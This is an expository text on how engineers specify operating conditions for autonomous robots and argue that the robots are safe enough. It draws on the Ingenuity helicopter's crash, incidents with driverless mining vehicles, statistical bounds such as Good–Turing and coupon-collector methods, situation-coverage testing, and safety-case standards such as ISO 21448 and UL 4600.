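NASA built the helicopter Ingenuity to show that flight on Mars was possible, with up to five flights planned over 30 days. Its navigation system used a downward-facing camera to track pebbles and other surface features, and its designers assumed that the ground would be flat and have plenty of these features. Both assumptions suited the first five flights. The helicopter then kept flying for almost three years and travelled more than 30 times farther than planned.

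The assumption of flat ground caused trouble first. Over a slope, the software wrongly calculated that the helicopter was veering, and its correction made the helicopter veer. According to NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022), engineers fixed this in late 2022 by giving the software maps of the terrain's height, and also added a way to avoid rocks when landing. The other assumption remained, because a height map doesn't give the camera more features to track.

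On 22 December 2023, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity's Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The navigation system began to perform poorly. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and SpaceNews reports that the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for.

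Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. About 20 seconds after take-off, the helicopter's navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. A ground robot might simply stop, but a helicopter has to land, and Ingenuity had lost the speed estimates it needed to land gently. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that it most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways and tilted suddenly, which snapped its rotor blades. The investigators had little data from the landing, and fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may have contributed.

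The designers knew that the camera needed features to track, and they chose a narrow set of conditions for the helicopter. Designing for all the terrain in the crater would have been excessive for five test flights, and the extra flights were a bonus. The operators later flew the helicopter outside those conditions. The omission was in the later plans, which included no safe way to land if the camera found nothing to track.

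The investigators recommended navigation that works over ground with few features, and better handling of data after a fault. Researchers working on a larger Mars helicopter are also removing the assumption that the ground is flat. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) notes that ground height in one Martian canyon system can vary by as much as 8,000 metres over a short distance.

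### How far a controlled workplace helps

Engineers can shorten the list of conditions by changing the robot's surroundings. Assembly plants control them most strictly, so much that Leahy and colleagues don't count the robots there as autonomous. Mines control them less strictly, but the NSW Resources Regulator (2025) includes the layout of vehicle areas and the separation of people from vehicles among its critical controls for autonomous equipment, along with collision avoidance.

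The mining company Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its other sites. For 100 trucks that each work 20 hours a day, that is about one near miss every five years compared with two a year. BHP said that its autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had 75% fewer collisions than trucks at its non-autonomous mines. Both sets of figures come from the companies. Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are also mostly in Australia, so they may differ from its other sites in ways besides automation.

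Counts of all incidents are less consistent. Pascoe and colleagues found an average of 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks, only about a tenth lower than the 968 for trucks with drivers. The Jimblebar study reported that the overall rate there fell from 590 to 51 over the same financial years. The two studies may count incidents or hours differently. Driverless trucks could also have far fewer dangerous incidents but nearly as many minor ones.

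Keeping people away also limits the harm when engineers can't list every condition a robot will meet. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and one of its tyres exploded, damaging the cab, but nobody was inside. The two collisions on wet roads didn't put anyone at risk either.

But separation is an assumption, and it holds only while people maintain it. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, semi-autonomous dozers pushed earth along fixed strips, and a rule barred machines with drivers from any strip in use. An excavator entered an active strip while clearing loose material. A dozer reversed into the excavator and kept pushing toward its programmed position for about 14 seconds. It stopped only after its tracks lost grip and the control system registered a fault. The trainee supervising three dozers was busy with a problem on another one, and no collision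 avoidance system was working. The excavator's operator wasn't hurt.

A mine's map can also stop matching the site. In a 2014 collision at Jimblebar, a driverless truck turned into the path of a water cart at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the collision to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads. The cart's driver had a screen that displayed the truck's route but wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going.

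These cases suggest that a machine's normal cycle inside a closed area can be described almost completely. Describing everyone who may have to enter the area, such as water cart drivers and the crews who recover stopped trucks, is much harder. Some newer mines are making this harder still by running driverless and human-driven trucks on the same roads.

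## Estimating what is missing and arguing that enough has been specified

Engineers have to decide when they have specified enough, even for a robot in a closed mine or a locked waste store. They can't count omissions directly, but they can use the robot's record to measure how often it fails and how often it still meets something new, and use both figures to argue that it is safe enough to use.

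### What a run without failures shows

Suppose 25 robots like the one in the waste store each make 20 rounds a day, or 500 missions a day between them, and complete 10,000 missions without a failure. Their true failure rate may still be above zero. If each mission fails independently with probability p, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

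(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After twenty days and 10,000 missions without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows for the fleet failing about once a week.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, the fleet would need 3 million clean missions, which would take more than 16 years. Harper and Caleb-Solly describe this as a long-standing problem, because regulations often require failure rates several orders of magnitude lower than practical tests can demonstrate. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) say that testing alone gives no grounds for claiming that software has dangerous failures less often than once in 10,000 hours.

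The bound also assumes that future missions will resemble past ones. Twenty dry days provide little evidence about how the robot will perform on wet floors, and if the team changes the software, the earlier missions tested a different system. The bound also depends on somebody noticing the failures. If nobody counts contamination on the wheels as a failure, a robot could carry it out of room B 10,000 times without a recorded failure.

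### How often something new turns up

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next mission will show a kind of situation nobody has seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of missions:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can pick one mission at random from the log and check whether any other mission is of the same kind. If 12 kinds occurred only once in 10,000 missions, the chance of finding no match is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. At that rate, with 500 missions a day, the fleet can expect a new kind about every 1.7 days.

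The figure is rough, because a count as small as 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. It also doesn't indicate whether the new situations will be dangerous, since they could include a drum in an unfamiliar colour or a technician behind a rack.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to situations that have come up fewer than a chosen number of times, such as five, because one example is rarely enough to train or test a learned component. It also suggests weighting each situation by the harm a failure would cause. That helps with rare situations the team has seen, but nobody can weight a situation that hasn't happened yet.

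### Deciding when to stop collecting data

In the coupon-collector problem, someone buys packets of football pictures until they have the whole set. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use it to decide when a team can stop recording traffic:

1. Sort the recorded situations into types, such as "lane change", and work out how common each type is.
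2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability such as 1 in 1,000, and scale down the others to make room.
3. Simulate drawing situations at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeat this many times.
4. Find how many draws were enough in 95% of the simulations.

If the team has already recorded more situations than this, and no new type has appeared, it can stop.

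With 15 invented types of motorway situation and an imaginary type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the number of recordings needed was 2,991, close to the 3,000 given by the 3/n rule. The figures are close because the imaginary type was much rarer than the others, which had nearly always appeared by then. In another example, a team that has 50,000 recordings and wants 99% confidence can look for a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, which takes 46,561 recordings, but not one with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, which would take 512,982.

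Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first of these figures that there is a 99% probability that no missing type is that common. The calculation shows only that such a type, if it existed, would have had a 99% probability of turning up, which is a weaker claim.

The method also considers only one missing type at a time. If there are 1,000 missing types, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, one mission in 100 will involve one of them. The fleet would meet five a day, even though each type is too rare for the team to worry about. The Good–Turing estimate suits this case better because it covers all the missing types together.

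Hauer and colleagues warn that more data won't help if it comes from the wrong place. For example, a team that records only on flat land is unlikely to find the situations that are common in mountains. The researchers assume that recordings are independent, and admit that it is hard to choose a suitable probability for the imaginary type.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried the method on real recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second stretches of traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table gives the number of recordings needed for 95% confidence:

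| Categories | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The network learned its categories from 9,841 recordings. The same data meet the 1-in-1,000 standard for completeness with 64 categories but fall far short of it with 128.

Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of categories makes no difference, but the disagreement is narrower than this suggests. The number of categories hardly matters in the last column, where the imaginary category is the rarest. In the first column, dividing the traffic more finely creates real categories that are rarer than the imaginary one, and the team has to wait to record those too. Hauer and colleagues saw the same effect in an invented city with some very rare types, which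 needed 46,007 recordings.

The exact figures may be unreliable because Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulations than the method calls for. They also used roughly equal numbers of recordings in which a car stayed in lane, moved left or moved right, so the proportions don't match those on the road.

### Covering situations on purpose

Engineers can also create situations in a simulator and measure how wide a range they have tested. Alexander and colleagues call this measure situation coverage, and give the example of a delivery robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a crash. Its software has no category for snow and treats the white verge as grass, so the robot slides towards a group of children. Tests of every line of code and every requirement could miss this, because neither the code nor the requirements deal with snow. Someone listing types of weather and terrain is more likely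 to find the problem, because the list doesn't start from the software's design.

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, applied the idea to a drone that surveys an underground mine. They chose five features with two values each:

- The route does or doesn't turn a corner.
- There is or isn't an obstacle in the way.
- The waypoints are all in open space, or at least one is near a wall.
- The lights are on or the mine is completely dark.
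- A person is or isn't present.

This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. In one of the dark ones, the drone turned a corner and hit a bar. The grid omits dust, airflow, moisture and methane, which are in the full description of the mine, so even tests with 100% coverage would include no dust. Proma and colleagues call the space of possible situations limitless and say that their approach doesn't settle how much testing is enough.

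Every such grid assumes that the robot will behave, or at least fail, the same way in all situations that share a cell. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. The obstacle in the published mine tests was a block 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide. A cable hanging from the roof would belong in the same cell, but the drone might not detect it.

Experiments have produced different results on how much situation coverage helps. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, it was only very slightly better than random testing at finding planted faults. *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) found a much larger difference in the mine simulator by concentrating on risky situations. Rules based on expert knowledge gave each situation a risk score, higher for poor light and narrow tunnels, and the drone flew only in situations that scored above 0.7.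 Proma planted five faults and tested each in ten runs. The risky situations exposed a fault in 48 of 50 runs, and random ones in 12 of 50.

Proma doesn't report how the drone performed in the risky situations without a planted fault. Since the drone had already crashed in the dark in the earlier study, some of the 48 detections may have had little to do with the faults. The scores also depend on dangers that experts already recognise. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander propose situation coverage for factory robots that work beside people, where the dangers come from the many ways a person and a robot can interact.

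### Adding probabilities to the operating domain

Tests that concentrate on risky situations are good for finding faults but can't show how often a robot will fail in ordinary use. To measure that, tests have to reflect how common each situation is. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the figure there is 90.7%.

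Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to a structured description of the operational design domain (ODD). In the main example, a driverless train, the description covers track, signals, weather and other traffic. A table of probabilities for every combination of values would be too large to maintain, so engineers specify how common each value, such as strong wind, is by itself and write simple functions for how values depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, which a computer can use to draw a representative set of tests or reweight the results of old ones.

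The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000, and engineers expect the true rate to be half that. Distinguishing the two rates with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 31,500 tests under Wiesbrock's formula. This is about ten times the 3,000 that the 3/n rule requires, because Wiesbrock's formula allows for some failures.

As with the battery rule in FRET, an average can hide a complete failure in a rare condition. Wiesbrock's model lets engineers set a separate limit for one condition, such as a person being present, by fixing it and drawing the rest at random, but they have to know which condition to fix.

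### When the vocabulary is incomplete

Wiesbrock's model assumes that the description covers the whole ODD. The other methods rely on similar assumptions because they all count situations, which requires people or software to first decide what makes two situations different.

Suppose the waste-store log records the door, the battery, the dose and the route. If there was dust in the air on 300 of the 10,000 missions, those missions look like the others in the log, and the Good–Turing estimate stays at 0.12%. If the team adds dust to the log, some common combinations may split into versions with and without dust, one of which happened only once. The estimate would then rise, although the missions were the same.

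Pal and colleagues observed this in data from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the angle of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. At each step, a larger share of the data fell into kinds with too few examples. In another dataset, divided still more finely, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. The exact shares are uncertain, partly because the two people's recordings overlapped and so weren't independent. But by definition, merging kinds can only make coverage look better, so a figure based on a coarse vocabulary is a minimum for what is poorly covered.

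The problem remains when a neural network does the sorting. Roßberg and colleagues gave their network the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it could form a category for wet roads only if rain changed how people drove. Other researchers measure how well recorded driving covers an ODD, including de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. Roßberg and colleagues object that the approach of de Gelder and colleagues describes situations with tags chosen by experts, and can't detect a situation that has no tag.

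The Good–Turing estimate is the easiest of these methods to protect because it doesn't need a fixed list. Staff could watch video from a sample of missions and describe anything odd in their own words, adding new kinds as they found them. They would probably notice dust and technicians, but they wouldn't see contamination on the wheels.

### Two ways to argue that a robot is safe enough

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Harper and Caleb-Solly compare two kinds of argument that a safety case can contain.

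In the first, engineers estimate the remaining risk and show that it is below a limit. Suppose the limit for the waste store is 10 serious events per million patrols, and the team estimates 2 from hitting a rack, 1 from a dead battery and 3 from a high reading that never arrives. The total is 6, so the robot passes. However, this total includes only the hazards the team listed. If the robot also spreads contamination on one patrol in 1,000, and the team didn't list that hazard, the true total is 1,006.

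This argument still has advantages. Engineers can use it to compare the robot with a limit that somebody else has set and to see which hazards deserve the most work. Other engineers can also challenge each number. Harper and Caleb-Solly doubt that the argument can be strong for an autonomous robot, because the number of things the robot may meet is uncertain and tests are too short to measure rare events. Simulation doesn't solve this. If an event never occurs in a simulator, engineers can't tell whether it is rare in the world or whether the simulator leaves out its cause.

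In the second kind of argument, engineers show that they have reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", as Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires. A developer can meet this duty by showing that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable, that no better practicable means existed, or that the cause of harm lay outside the scope of the undertaking.

The argument that enough has been specified fails if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified a hazard that the team overlooked, however hard the team worked. The evidence therefore has to show that the team searched systematically, considered every practicable safeguard, and compared each one's costs with its benefits. Harper and Caleb-Solly developed ESHA, the survey of a robot's surroundings, to support this kind of argument. It can help show that analysts considered every category of thing, such as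 people or surfaces, even if they couldn't list every example.

This standard is better suited to hazards nobody could have foreseen, because it doesn't require a number for them. But the team may do everything practicable and still have a robot that is too dangerous to use. Harper and Caleb-Solly say that engineering analysis can't settle how much remaining risk is acceptable, and leave that decision to legislators. The standard may also be hard to meet in an open environment, where a critic can nearly always suggest another place to look for hazards.

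### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

The British nuclear industry uses both arguments together. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) gives an example safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent reactor fuel more than ten metres deep. A site operator has to show that the risk is tolerable, meaning below a level that would be unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and that it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the industry's usual wording of the duty under the 1974 Act. It usually meets the second requirement by following established good practice, and compares costs and benefits where good practice doesn't fit.

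The example concentrates on collisions with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis put the possible radiation dose below 2 millisieverts, which is less than an average person receives from natural sources in a year. They offer two ways to reduce the risk:

| | Method 1: guard | Method 2: verified control |
|---|---|---|
| How it detects a collision | Whiskers around the robot press switches | An image classifier and a separate sensor, such as ultrasound, either of which can raise the alarm |
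| What it does | Cuts power to the propellers | Applies rules to choose an action, such as steering away |
| Main evidence | A simple device with a predictable failure rate | A proof that the rules choose correctly, plus timers that trigger a stop if the response is late |
| Ready for use | Yes, in their judgement | Not until better tools exist |

The quantified argument is much easier with the guard. If the robot would hit something on one survey in 100 without it, and the whiskers fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, the risk is one collision in 100,000 surveys. For Method 2, Anderson and Dennis think nobody can yet give a defensible figure for the image classifier, so the claim relies on the separate sensor and on software developed to an established safety standard.

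The reasonably practicable standard also favours the guard today. The guard is cheap and available, so an operator would struggle to justify leaving it out. The tools for Method 2 are still academic software, which is a good reason not to require that method. This could change as the tools improve, because a robot that steers around an obstacle can do more than one that just stops. But Anderson and Dennis say the simplest effective measure is always preferable, and they doubt that a site would need both.

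Neither method protects against a hazard that isn't on the list. The list for the pond also includes splashes from the propellers, a hydrogen explosion and a broken-down robot that nobody can retrieve. Cutting the power might make retrieval harder, so someone who analysed only collisions could approve the guard without considering how to get the robot back. Anderson and Dennis call the first hazard analysis probably the most crucial task in the robot's development. But in their example they assume it has already been done and has found the collision hazard, and they leave placeholders for documents that a real project would supply. The nuclear regulator and the operator of the Sellafield site commented on the safety case, but no site has used it.

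### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 is the main standard for harm that road vehicles cause when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor can't cope with glare. The current edition (ISO, 2022) replaced one from 2019. It covers how to identify hazards, evaluate their risk and set criteria for accepting the risk that remains, so it leans towards the first kind of argument. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that the standard requires developers to determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, even though nobody can anticipate every such case in an open ODD. A Good–Turing estimate could help developers estimate how often new cases will arise, but not how much harm they would do.

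According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), ISO 21448 isn't enough for the higher levels of automation, and UL 4600 and ISO 5083 complement it. UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its current edition, the third, is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which added driverless lorries. The standard requires a safety case and supplies long lists of prompts, but warns that the lists aren't exhaustive and that meeting its requirements may not be sufficient.

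The first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a log of hazards but didn't prescribe a method for finding them. It called for assessors to check that the safety case was reasonably complete. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Such an audit can find a claim that lacks evidence. It might also reveal a missing hazard if the assessor knows the site, but this isn't guaranteed.

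The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning. Rabe counts 72 objectives in it and built his method of linking data to an ODD around them. The method checks the data only against conditions the ODD lists, so if the waste-store team never listed wet floors, a dataset with no wet floors could pass.
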